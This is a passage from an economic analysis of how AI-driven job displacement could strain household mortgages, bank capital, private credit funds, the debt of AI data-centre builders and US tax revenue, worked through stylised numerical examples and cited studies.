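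Despite the paper's title, the bad outcome in Bayraktar's model comes from lower saving and faster wear on capital, not from a shortage of customers. Prices and wages adjust freely, and household savings finance equipment. The assumptions behind the bad outcome are severe. When the model's automation index reaches one half, about 80 percent of paid low-skill tasks have disappeared, while productivity is only about 9 percent higher. The share of existing equipment that must be replaced each year rises from 6 percent to 18.5 percent, and low-skilled workers find it harder to move up. Bayraktar calls this a stress test, and simply assuming that AI helps people gain skills raises consumption and output substantially.

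The July revision, retitled *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, places the United States near the boundary between the good and bad scenarios, based on indicators such as AI adoption and share ownership. It no longer treats the comparison as proof that firms automate too much. Its benchmark combines household consumption with the pay of low-skilled workers, weighted to reflect political priorities, so the comparison can show who gains and loses but not whether the market is inefficient.

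In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) find that automation can be inefficient when displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to cover their expenses until then. Suppose automation lowers a worker's income by $100 this year and raises it by $108 next year. A worker who borrows the $100 at 5 percent repays $105 and comes out ahead, but one who can only borrow on a credit card at 20 percent repays $120 and is worse off. Firms compare present costs and future gains at market interest rates, so they ignore how much harder it is for such workers to wait.

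A government that cared only about efficiency would therefore slow automation. In Beraja and Zorzi's quantitative model, this raises welfare by 4 percent, and the gains are substantial even when social insurance is generous. The result assumes that the government cannot fully solve the borrowing problem by other means.

Slow re-employment and limited credit are enough to cause this problem, and past layoffs provide good evidence for both. Unlike the layoff trap, it would arise even with a single firm, and it doesn't require weak sales or an interest rate stuck near zero. Beraja and Zorzi's argument is therefore the stronger case for slowing automation, although its strength depends on how much displaced workers have saved and can borrow when their wages stop.

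## Household debt, mortgages and bank losses

A household whose wages stop can keep paying its debts until its savings run out. The worker described earlier owes lenders $28,000 a year, roughly the cost of a $300,000 thirty-year mortgage at 6 percent plus a car loan. Suppose the household needs another $2,000 a month for food, utilities and insurance, has $22,000 in savings, and receives its $15,000 in benefits over six months. The money runs out in the ninth month. If the household then buys food before paying its loans, it will have missed three mortgage payments by the eleventh month, the point at which researchers usually count a mortgage as in default.

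If a partner brought home $3,000 a month, the same savings would last more than two years. A single earner with only $4,000 in savings, the median among the unemployed households in the JPMorgan data, would run out in about two months. Default rates could therefore stay low for most of a year after a wave of layoffs among people with decent savings.

### What makes a borrower default

Some borrowers may default because they are underwater, meaning they owe more than the home is worth, and walking away saves them money. Others may default because a layoff, illness or divorce leaves them unable to pay. Default may also require both negative equity and a loss of income, in which case the borrower would have kept paying, or sold the home, if it had been worth more than the loan.

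In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase customers to separate defaults caused by setbacks such as lost income from defaults by borrowers who walk away because they owe more than their homes are worth. Bank records don't show every illness or divorce, or how much income someone has to lose before they stop paying, so Ganong and Noel used a comparison group of borrowers who defaulted although their homes were worth more than their loans. These borrowers had nothing to gain by walking away, so a setback must have caused their defaults, and their incomes fell sharply in the months before.

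Underwater borrowers' incomes fell almost as much before default as those of the comparison group. The difference can be used to estimate how many of them had a life event. For example, suppose monthly income falls by an average of $1,000 in the comparison group and $940 among underwater defaulters. If a life event reduces income by the same amount in both groups, 94 percent of the underwater defaulters must have had one. The other 6 percent defaulted only because their homes were worth less than they owed.

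| Cause of default among underwater borrowers | Share of defaults |
|---|---|
| Negative equity (owing more than the home is worth) alone | 6% |
| A life event, such as losing income, alone | 70% |
| Both, where neither would have been enough | 24% |

Without the life events, 94 percent of these defaults would not have happened, while eliminating negative equity would have prevented 30 percent. Earlier studies had estimated that 30 to 70 percent of defaulters simply walked away without such an event. Ganong and Noel attribute the difference mainly to those studies measuring life events poorly. They found that almost no borrowers walked away, in any year from 2008 to 2015 or at any income level, until their loans reached about twice the value of the home. The evidence is less direct for dividing the 94 percent into defaults that needed only a life event (70 percent) and those that also needed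 negative equity (24 percent), because that split also relies on an estimate of how falling house prices affect default.

Using a long-running household survey, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues found in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* that households with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as those with an employed head. Older research had found a weak link between unemployment and default because it used regional unemployment rates, which reveal little about which borrowers have lost their jobs. A lender that relies on regional rates could miss layoffs concentrated in one well-paid occupation.

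### What protects the lender

Home equity, the value of the home minus the loan, protects lenders better than it protects borrowers. An unemployed owner may have $150,000 of equity and still miss payments, because selling takes months and few lenders will lend against the home to someone without a job. The lender can eventually sell the home and recover its money. The table shows what the lender would lose on a $300,000 mortgage if selling costs 10% of the sale price.

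| Value of the home before the layoffs | Lender's loss if prices hold | Lender's loss if prices fall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $0 | $16,500 |
| $315,000 | $16,500 | $101,550 |

Layoffs that are spread across the country do little damage to most local housing markets. But if a city's main employers all cut staff in the same year, many owners try to sell at once while fewer people can afford to buy. Home prices then fall, even for owners who still have jobs. Falling prices also lead to more defaults. Based on the shares Ganong and Noel estimate, life events such as job loss cause about 34 percent more defaults among underwater borrowers than they would if those borrowers had equity (94 defaults instead of 70).

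Most American mortgages have an interest rate fixed for the whole term, so rising rates cannot push an existing borrower into default. But lower rates help only borrowers who take out a new loan. Refinancing the $300,000 mortgage at 5.1 percent would save about $170 a month, but lenders ask for proof of income. In countries where most mortgages have variable rates, a central bank can reduce an unemployed borrower's payments by cutting rates, and the borrower does not have to apply for a new loan.

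### Which debts go unpaid first

Households short of cash usually stop paying their credit cards first, since the card company has nothing to repossess. They try to keep their home and the car they may need for their next job. But after house prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, many borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth fell behind on the mortgage while keeping up their car and card payments.

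The table shows household debt by type and the share of each type that large banks would lose in a severe recession. The debt figures come from Kommersant's *Задолженность американцев по кредитным картам достигла рекордных $1,29 трлн* (2026), and the loss rates from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026).

| Type of debt | US households owe (third quarter of 2026) | Banks' projected loss rate |
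|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.4 trillion | 1.5% |
| Home equity credit lines | $481 billion | 3.2% |
| Car loans | $1.73 trillion | 7.3% |
| Student loans | $1.66 trillion | 7.3% |
| Credit cards | $1.29 trillion | 17.1% |

The Federal Reserve gives one combined rate for car loans, student loans and other consumer loans. The rates also depend on how much a lender recovers by selling the home or car, so they are only a rough guide to which loans households default on first.

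Total household debt reached $19.1 trillion in the third quarter, and borrowers were behind on 5 percent of it, up from 4.7 percent three months earlier. That share is close to its level before the pandemic and far below its level in the financial crisis (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*). More borrowers fell behind on mortgages and car loans, but the flow of mortgages into serious delinquency (at least 90 days late) was still "low by historical standards". In the second quarter, the New York Fed counted about 55,000 people with a new foreclosure and 137,000 with a new bankruptcy.

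The weakness is mostly among people with lower incomes. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* reported that mortgage delinquencies had risen most in low-income areas with worsening job markets. By November 2026, the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods was growing, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). If AI were already causing widespread defaults among office workers, more of the weakness would probably be among people with higher incomes.

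### Well-paid borrowers with good credit scores

Mortgage lenders have become much more selective since the housing bubble of 2003 to 2006. Most new mortgages now go to people with credit scores above 760, near the top of the scale, and almost none go to people with scores below 620 (McBride, 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*). The New York Fed has attributed the low rate of late payments to strict lending standards and ample home equity (Calculated Risk, 2025, *NY Fed Q3 Report*).

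In the Citrini essay's scenario, these supposedly safe mortgages become a danger once AI takes office jobs. The argument has a sound basis. A credit score summarises how someone has handled debt and contains no information about whether AI can do their work. Lenders also check the applicant's salary, but only when they make the loan. Ganong and Noel's results suggest that high earners, like everyone else, default mainly when their income falls.

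But a good credit score usually goes with savings, equity and often a partner's salary, which delay default or reduce the lender's loss. The partner's salary is the least reliable of these because people in exposed jobs tend to live with partners whose jobs are also exposed, as Rockall and colleagues found.

If all three million displaced workers in the running example each had a $300,000 mortgage, they would owe $900 billion, about 7 percent of US mortgage debt. If one million of them defaulted, lenders would lose nothing as long as every home had been worth $450,000 and prices held. If prices fell by 30 percent, lenders would lose $16.5 billion, or about $102 billion if every home had been worth only $315,000 before the fall. The hidden risk is therefore real, but it would become large only if lasting job losses coincided with a fall in house prices.

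Banks would bear only part of these losses. The loss figures in the Federal Reserve's test imply that the country's largest banks hold about $1.5 trillion of first mortgages, roughly a ninth of the total. Federal agencies and the government-controlled companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee most other mortgages, so the government would bear much of the loss. Mortgages too large for these guarantees stay mainly with banks and go mostly to high earners, so layoffs of senior office staff would hurt banks most directly through these loans.

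### How import competition changed household debt

American manufacturing regions lost income in a similar way after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) compared household borrowing in regions whose industries were more and less exposed to foreign competition. Debt grew faster in the more exposed regions, mainly because owners borrowed against their homes, and the effect was concentrated where house prices were rising strongly.

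An earlier version of the study, Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2018), covers 2000 to 2007 and measures exposure to foreign competition using industries' shipping costs, since goods that are cheap to ship face more of it. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) accounted for 30 percent of the variation between regions in the growth of household debt burdens. In a summary for the New York Fed, *Did Import Competition Boost Household Debt Demand?*, Barrot and colleagues argue that displaced workers' demand for mortgage credit left many households more vulnerable when the housing market declined.

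Borrowing can hide the damage that displacement does for years. As long as house prices rise, spending holds up and few people default, but owners use up the equity that would have protected them and their lenders. The comparison is between regions, so some of the extra debt may belong to people who kept their jobs. Credit was also unusually easy to get before 2007, and a laid-off worker would find it harder to borrow against a home today.

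Home equity borrowing is growing again. Balances on home equity credit lines had risen for 17 quarters in a row by mid-2026, and Kommersant reports that the $23 billion increase in the third quarter was the largest since 2005. Nothing links this growth to AI. A more likely reason is that owners with low fixed-rate mortgages would rather open a credit line than refinance the whole loan at a higher rate. The balances are also small compared with the $13.4 trillion of mortgage debt.

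### The Federal Reserve's stress test

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment rises from 4.5 percent in late 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30 percent, share prices by 58 percent and output by 4.6 percent.

The 32 banks in the test would lose $708 billion over nine quarters, including $203 billion on credit cards and only $22.5 billion on first mortgages. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares capital with assets weighted by risk, would drop from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent and then recover to 12.7 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) requires at least 4.5 percent, plus buffers that vary by bank. The weakest bank, First Citizens,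 would fall to 6.7 percent.

Capital falls so little because the banks would also earn $719 billion before losses, slightly more than they would lose. These earnings absorb losses before capital does, so even a card lender with very high losses can stay profitable. Synchrony, for example, would lose about a fifth of its loans but still make $8.8 billion before tax.

The running example's three million job losses raise unemployment by 1.8 percentage points, about a third of the rise in the test. To match the test, employers would have to displace more than nine million people, with none of them finding work. The test's losses on mortgages, cards and other consumer loans total about $285 billion, so a proportional loss in the running example would be roughly $95 billion. This is probably too high, because some of the test's losses occur in normal times and the running example has no crash in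 house prices. Workers earning $100,000 may owe more than the average unemployed person, but the large banks could still cover a loss of this size from ordinary earnings.

The test leaves out thousands of community banks and credit unions, many of which lend in a single city or to the staff of a single employer. A wave of layoffs that hardly affects JPMorgan Chase could ruin one of them.

### From bank losses to less lending

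Losses can lead banks to cut lending even when they are not close to failure. Suppose a bank has $12.80 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets and loses $1.60. To return to its old ratio without raising money from shareholders, it would have to shrink those assets by 12.5 percent. For all 32 banks in the test, that would come to about $1.6 trillion. They could also cut dividends, issue new shares or accept a lower ratio for a while, since their extra capital is meant to absorb losses.

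When lenders cut back, sales soon fall. The New York Fed recorded $211 billion of new car loans in the second quarter of 2026. If lenders lent a tenth less, households would borrow about $84 billion less over a year, which is close to the $99 billion that displaced workers cut from their spending in the running example. Sales would fall by less than $84 billion because some buyers would pay cash or choose a cheaper car. But lenders would also turn away many people who had kept their jobs. Dealers and carmakers would then lay off staff, some of whom would miss their own payments.

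In the fast path of the IMF's scenario exercise, Barhoumi and colleagues describe this loop, in which falling incomes lead to bank losses and then to tighter credit, but they do not estimate its size. Displacement by AI could also make lenders cautious before they lose any money. A bank that doubts whether accountants will have work in five years has reason to refuse all of them thirty-year mortgages or lower their card limits. House prices could then fall in cities with many accountants, even if most of those accountants keep their jobs.

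### If unemployment stays high

In the Federal Reserve's scenario, unemployment has fallen back to 8 percent by early 2029, and household income after tax and inflation falls by only about 1 percent before it recovers. Banks' capital is lowest in the fourth quarter of 2026, well before unemployment peaks, because banks set money aside early for expected losses. If the expected recovery did not arrive, they would have to set aside more.

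A lasting loss of earnings also weakens the remedies that work in ordinary recessions. A payment holiday suits a borrower who will soon return to the same salary, but a displaced worker may return to lower pay and a larger debt. Skipping a year of payments on a $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent adds about $18,000 to the balance. A worker rehired at $75,000 would take home $52,500, and the old loan payments would absorb 53 percent of that, up from 40 percent before the job loss. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pay cut among displaced workers in Pennsylvania. Defaults could therefore stay high even after unemployment fell.

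Large banks could probably survive several such years. If losses and earnings both continued at the pace in the test, the banks would roughly break even. If their earnings before losses were a quarter lower, they would lose about $80 billion a year, but their capital at its lowest point would still be some $840 billion above the 4.5 percent minimum. Banks would restrict lending long before they used up that surplus, so years of scarce credit are more likely than the collapse of the largest banks. This calculation assumes that losses on company, commercial property and other non-household loans are no worse than in the test, where they make up $340 billion of the $625 billion in loan losses.

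## Company revenue, debt and default

Companies borrow from the banks in the Federal Reserve's stress test and from bondholders, insurers and investment funds, which the test does not cover. Automation can help or hurt a company's ability to repay its debts, because the company gains from its own layoffs but may lose sales when other employers lay people off.

### One company's interest payments

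Suppose a company has annual sales of $100 million, operating costs of $85 million and debt of $100 million at 8 percent interest. Its operating profit is $15 million and its interest bill is $8 million. Lenders compare the two using interest cover:

interest cover = operating profit ÷ interest = 15 ÷ 8 = 1.9

The company could automate 150 jobs that pay $100,000 each. If AI costs 30 percent of the wage, as in the running example, the company saves $15 million in wages and pays $4.5 million for AI, so its costs fall by $10.5 million.

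| | Sales | Operating costs | Operating profit | Interest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $85 million | $15 million | 1.9 |
| Company automates, sales hold | $100 million | $74.5 million | $25.5 million | 3.2 |
| Sales fall 10%, no automation | $90 million | $85 million | $5 million | 0.6 |
| Sales fall 10%, company automates | $90 million | $74.5 million | $15.5 million | 1.9 |

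Without automation, a 10 percent fall in sales cuts the company's operating profit by two-thirds and leaves it $3 million short of its interest bill, whereas with automation it can pay the interest as easily as it could before sales fell.

The table assumes that other costs stay the same when sales fall. This is too pessimistic for a shop, which buys less stock when it sells less. If $34 million of the costs fell in proportion to sales, cover without automation would fall only to about 1.05. But the assumption fits a company that has to cut its prices, because it still serves the same customers.

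Automation can therefore raise one company's profit and bankrupt another. If one of two such competitors automates and cuts its prices by 10 percent, its earnings are still 1.9 times its interest payments. The other has to match that price to keep its customers, and its earnings fall to 0.6 times its interest payments. This shortfall gives it a more urgent reason to lay off staff than competition alone would.

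Companies in other industries lose sales too. In the running example, 150 displaced workers cut their spending by about $5 million a year. If a single company like this one lost that much in sales and its costs did not change, its cover would fall from 1.9 to 1.25.

### From missed interest to insolvency

A company with interest cover below 1 can keep paying interest for a while from its cash, a bank credit line or the sale of a building. It can also ask the lender to add the unpaid interest to the debt, which is called payment in kind. Whether the lender should agree depends on the company's future profits.

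Suppose buyers value the company at 12 times its annual operating profit, or $180 million. If profit drops to $5 million for a single year, the company is short of cash but still worth much more than its $100 million debt. If buyers expect profit to stay at $5 million, the company is worth only $60 million and is insolvent. The company can also become insolvent while its profit holds. If buyers fear that AI will destroy its business in a few years, they might pay only 6 times profit, or $90 million, which is less than the debt. Profit would still cover interest 1.9 times, so the company would run into trouble only when the loan fell due and nobody would refinance it.

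Many loans also contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping interest cover above 1.5. The example company would break that promise if its sales fell by just over 3 percent. A breach counts as a default even if the company has made every payment, and lets the lender demand a higher interest rate or more money from the owners.

Interest rates matter as much as sales for a heavily indebted company. A one-point rise on a variable-rate loan of $100 million would cut the company's cover from 1.9 to 1.7. Central banks have recently been raising rates because of higher energy prices, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Markets expect further increases.

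### Companies that sell to households

If the sales lost in the running example were spread evenly across companies, they would hardly threaten any of them. With the multiplier, displaced workers and those who depend on their spending buy $132 billion less, about 0.6 percent of US household spending. The example company's cover would fall from 1.9 to 1.8. Its sales would have to fall by 7 percent to bring cover down to 1. A 7 percent fall in all household spending would be about $1.6 trillion, roughly the loss if 35 million workers lost their jobs and nobody else spent more.

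The losses would be uneven, however. If the first $99 billion fell entirely on restaurants, clothes shops, entertainment and other businesses that together receive a tenth of household spending, their sales would drop by more than 4 percent. With fixed costs, that drop would reduce cover at the example company to 1.3. A restaurant chain in a city with many office layoffs could lose a far larger share of its sales, and it cannot easily replace its cooks with AI.

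### Software and outsourcing companies

Some companies sell what AI can now produce. A business that pays for accounting software may threaten to replace it with software written by AI, and the vendor may have to offer a discount to keep the contract. The vendor keeps its customers, but its revenue falls while its support costs stay the same, as in the third row of the table. Many vendors also charge for each user, so they lose revenue when customers employ fewer people. Outsourcing companies are at greater risk because they sell the labour of call-centre staff, programmers and clerks directly.

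Software companies can also use AI to write their own code, which lets them cut costs faster than a restaurant chain can. But their rivals can do the same, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

Investors reacted to this threat in February 2026. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that software shares fell especially hard on the Monday after the Citrini essay appeared. Later that week Block, a payments company, said it would cut 40 percent of its staff because of AI, and its shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day as investors rewarded the expected savings on wages. An economist at Bank of America compared the sell-off to a bank run set off by unfounded rumours, and Citadel pointed out that demand for software engineers was 11 percent higher than a year earlier. Share prices are therefore weak evidence that software companies will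 fail, but low valuations reduce how much lenders can recover if they do.

### Private credit

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through the bond market. A typical borrower is a medium-sized company that a private equity firm has bought partly with borrowed money. The fund negotiates the loan directly with the company and usually keeps it until repayment. Most of these loans have variable interest rates and rank ahead of other debts if the company fails.

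Companies that sell software by subscription seemed ideal borrowers because their customers paid year after year. Private credit loans to these companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19 percent of all direct loans, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026).

The most detailed figures cover business development companies (BDCs), US funds that must report every loan to the securities regulator each quarter. There are about 170 of them, with some $550 billion in assets. They make about a fifth of US direct loans. Estimates of their software lending vary:

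- Barclays analysts put it at about 20 percent of BDC loans, but the true figure may be much larger, according to American Banker's *Private Credit Giants Try to Reassure Investors on AI Risks*.
- S&P Global Ratings counted roughly 29 percent of assets in software and related sectors, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *PIK usage in BDCs remains “broadly stable” despite software concerns* (2026).
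- Fischer, in *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*, arrived at 32 percent by classifying the borrowers one by one.

Much of the difference probably comes from classification. A company that sells billing software to hospitals can count as either software or healthcare.

According to American Banker, Ares, Blackstone and Blue Owl, three of the largest private credit managers, reviewed their software loans and told investors that senior loans were largely protected. Lenders do have some protection. If the example company is worth $180 million and owes $100 million, its owners lose the first $80 million of any fall in value. But the collateral is mostly computer code and customer contracts, which, unlike a house, may have little resale value if AI has made the product obsolete.

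### Defaults and strained borrowers

Private credit defaults are rising, though AI does not seem to be the main cause so far. *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026) reports that defaults at Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were the worst since 2021, while the industry was on course for a record year of fundraising. Defaults then nearly doubled in the third quarter, according to figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey cited in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026). Most of that rise came from broken covenants rather than missed payments, and healthcare, not software, was the hardest-hit sector.

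Signs of strain in software are mixed. Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* cites data showing credit stress at about 538 of the roughly 5,000 companies that BDCs had financed. Software companies were the largest group under stress, but they are also among the largest groups of borrowers. Fischer found that 8.4 percent of all BDC loans were valued below 90 percent of face value in early 2026, while payment in kind on software loans had become less common. About 12.8 percent of all BDC loans paid interest in kind in late 2025, slightly below the recent peak.

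According to *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), another BIS publication, neither BDCs nor their shareholders were yet treating software loans as riskier than other loans by July 2026, despite uncertainty about borrowers' revenue. This is only partly reassuring, because private loans rarely trade, so fund managers estimate their value themselves, and a company can pay interest for years before it has to refinance. New loans are already harder to find. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reports a decline in lending to software companies owned by private equity firms, with a few exceptions. Many existing loans fall due in 2028 and 2029.

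UBS, a Swiss bank, warned that private credit defaults could reach 13 percent if AI caused severe disruption, according to GMT8 Press' *AI Disruption Rekindles Credit Risk Fears*. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of loans, half financed by investors and half by a bank. If 13 percent of the loans defaulted and the fund recovered half of that money, it would lose $6.5 million. The investors would absorb that loss, which equals 13 percent of their stake before counting interest from the healthy loans, and the bank would lose nothing. So even a severe wave of software defaults would hurt fund investors long before it threatened banks.

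### Withdrawal limits, insurers and banks

Many BDCs let investors withdraw money every quarter, although the loans they make may run for five years or more. To avoid selling loans in a hurry, the funds commonly limit total withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund's value per quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1 billion, they receive $500 million and have to ask again for the rest.

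The limit protects the fund but gives investors a reason to request withdrawals early, or to request more than they need, if they expect others to do so. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026) presents research by the economists Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng, who see conditions similar to a bank run. Withdrawal requests are high, new money is scarce, the loans are hard to sell and bank credit is expensive. The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall* reports that withdrawals from the 52 funds in Goldstein and Zeng's sample exceeded new investment for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and that the funds held back $10.7 billion of requests.

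The pressure on funds has since eased somewhat. Kelly (2026), in *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*, quotes an executive who thought withdrawal requests might be "cresting", although the backlog would take time to clear. A fund that pays out $500 million a quarter and attracts little new money has to stop making loans. Software companies that need to refinance may then be unable to find a lender, even if their business is sound.

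Life insurers also invest customers' retirement savings in private loans. They are steadier lenders than funds because customers usually pay a penalty to withdraw early, but they borrow heavily relative to their capital. Banks lend to the funds and also give credit lines to many of the companies the funds lend to. A company in trouble may draw on its bank credit line just as its fund stops lending, which moves some of the risk back to the bank.

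### Borrowing by AI builders

Unlike software vendors, AI suppliers and the companies that build data centres need AI to earn a great deal of money soon. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) projected that outside investors would finance about half of AI investment, mostly through debt.

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, takes this figure from the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade (highly rated) debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

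Seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, had about $800 billion of debt on their books and more than $3 trillion of other commitments that do not count as debt. More than $1 trillion of these commitments were leases that had not yet started. The rest were guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a company to pay for a service even if it does not use it.

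These commitments help weaker companies borrow. A developer can set up a separate company that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to a technology giant. Lenders accept this because the giant has promised to pay the rent. Technology companies often create such entities with private credit firms, as economists at the Bank for International Settlements explain in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth*. Chipmakers can also promise to cover the loss if used chips sell for less than an agreed price. That guarantee would cost a chipmaker most when demand for chips is weak and its own sales are falling.

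The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, put the debts and commitments of the largest cloud companies at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that this total measures obligations, not recorded losses. The Bank expected these companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of investment-grade bonds worldwide. The figure is smaller than the Federal Reserve's because it leaves out chipmakers, data-centre developers and other borrowers.

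According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It also suggested that AI borrowing may be pushing up global interest rates. If so, the AI boom makes debt more expensive for software companies and restaurants even before they lose any customers to AI. The Bank still judged the UK financial system to be resilient.

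The Federal Reserve estimates that outstanding public debt for advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. Repaying it over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips, at 6 percent interest would cost borrowers about $260 billion a year. The $90 billion that AI suppliers receive in the running example would cover about a third of that, before they paid for electricity or staff. They would need the revenue from nearly nine million jobs like those in the example to cover it all.

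Data-centre buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, and the largest companies can repay some of their data-centre debt from their other businesses. AI can also earn money by helping workers or creating new products. But to the extent that AI revenue comes from wages employers no longer pay, the job losses that make data-centre loans safer also make office workers' mortgages riskier.

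### When AI fails and when it succeeds

A failed AI boom and mass displacement are opposite shocks.

| | AI earns much less than expected | AI succeeds and displaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI builders | Revenue too low to repay debt | Revenue rises |
| Software companies | Keep customers and prices | Lose customers or cut prices |
| Office workers | Most keep their jobs | Many lose their wages |
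| Companies that sell to households | Sales fall as share prices and construction drop | Sales fall as wages disappear |
| Main loan losses | Data centres and chips | Software companies and households |

Regulators and investors mostly worry about the risks in the first column. In a New York Fed survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. They cited uncertain returns on investment and a possible fall in AI shares, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Under Barhoumi and colleagues' fast path, by contrast, lenders face threats from both large job losses and heavy borrowing for AI equipment that may soon be obsolete.

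The same lenders often finance both software companies, which could default if AI succeeds, and data-centre developers, which could default if it disappoints. Private credit funds lend to both groups, and life insurers buy the riskier parts of data-centre debt. Lending to both groups can make a lender safer. Suppose a fund has lent $20 million to each and would lose a quarter of its loans to whichever group fails. It would lose $5 million whether AI succeeds or disappoints, while a fund with all $40 million in one group would lose either $10 million or nothing.

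The protection fails if AI works well but earns its builders little. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the price of using some leading AI models has fallen by more than 99 percent. If competition cut the AI bill in the running example from $90 billion to $30 billion, employers would save even more, displaced workers would still lose $300 billion, and AI builders would lose two-thirds of their revenue. The fund would lose $10 million because both the workers and the AI builders would default. Something similar happened after the telecom boom of the 1990s, when many network companies went bankrupt although internet traffic kept growing.

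A slump in household spending could also weaken the companies that guarantee data-centre leases. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Amazon runs the largest online shop in the United States.

Panic could also spread losses from one group to the other. Investors who cannot tell which loans are in danger may withdraw from every private credit fund. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr's warning that such opaque financing makes it "hard to know where risk resides". The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the boom. They would lose that much only if every borrower failed and nothing could be recovered, so actual losses would be far smaller.

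### Why most companies could cope

US companies as a whole have a lot of room to absorb lower sales. If half of the $132 billion in lost sales in the running example came out of profits, annual corporate earnings of $4.42 trillion would fall by 1.5 percent. The employers that automated would gain $210 billion before tax, so total profits would rise even as some companies failed.

Business debt also continues to fall relative to GDP, although it remains in the top quarter of its historical range, according to Federal Reserve findings summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. The Federal Reserve considers the overall risk from business and household borrowing moderate. The extra interest that investors demand on corporate bonds is below its long-run median, so they do not expect a wave of defaults, but they could be wrong, as they were before the 2008 crisis.

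The ECB found that euro area banks had plenty of capital and little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could still suffer losses through their links with investment funds. The largest AI builders have strong cash flows and needed to borrow less until this year.

Even if cloud companies' record earnings keep total profits high, a software vendor may still be unable to pay its interest. National averages do not show how many companies have interest cover close to 1, meaning that their earnings barely cover their interest payments. Defaults are most likely among companies that borrowed heavily in a buyout, cannot automate faster than their rivals and need to refinance within a few years.

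## Tax revenue when income moves from wages to profits

An employer that replaces staff with AI may find it easier to repay its debts, but the government usually collects less tax than it did when the same money was paid as wages. In the running example, the size of the loss depends on how much of the $90 billion AI bill the suppliers report as profit in the United States.

| | Suppliers report no US profit | Suppliers' whole revenue is US profit |
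|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on $300 billion of wages | −$90 billion | −$90 billion |
| Tax on employers' extra profit of $210 billion | +$42 billion | +$42 billion |
| Tax on AI suppliers' profit | $0 | +$18 billion |
| Net change | −$48 billion | −$30 billion |

The loss would shrink to $21 billion if the suppliers paid the whole $90 billion to American staff, because the government taxes wages at 30 percent. That is unlikely in a business that spends so much on chips and electricity.

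Weaker spending would reduce tax revenue further. If half of the suppliers' money is saved or goes abroad, total spending would be about $50 billion lower, as calculated earlier. Half of that would have been wages and half profits, so the government would lose another $12 billion. A 5 percent sales tax would bring in $2.5 billion less.

These sums are small for the United States as a whole. Federal receipts rose by $169 billion, or 3 percent, to a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year ending September 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). At a net loss of $16,000 per job, employers would have to automate more than ten million such jobs in a year to cancel that growth. Some public budgets are much more exposed than federal receipts as a whole.

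### Where federal revenue comes from

The table shows the Congressional Budget Office's 2026 forecast from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February. Customs duties have since fallen short of that forecast because the Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs.

| Source of federal revenue | Share of GDP | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 8.6% | $2,751 billion |
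| Payroll taxes | 5.7% | $1,826 billion |
| Customs duties | 1.3% | $418 billion |
| Corporate income taxes | 1.3% | $404 billion |
| Other | 0.6% | $197 billion |
| Total | 17.5% | $5,596 billion |

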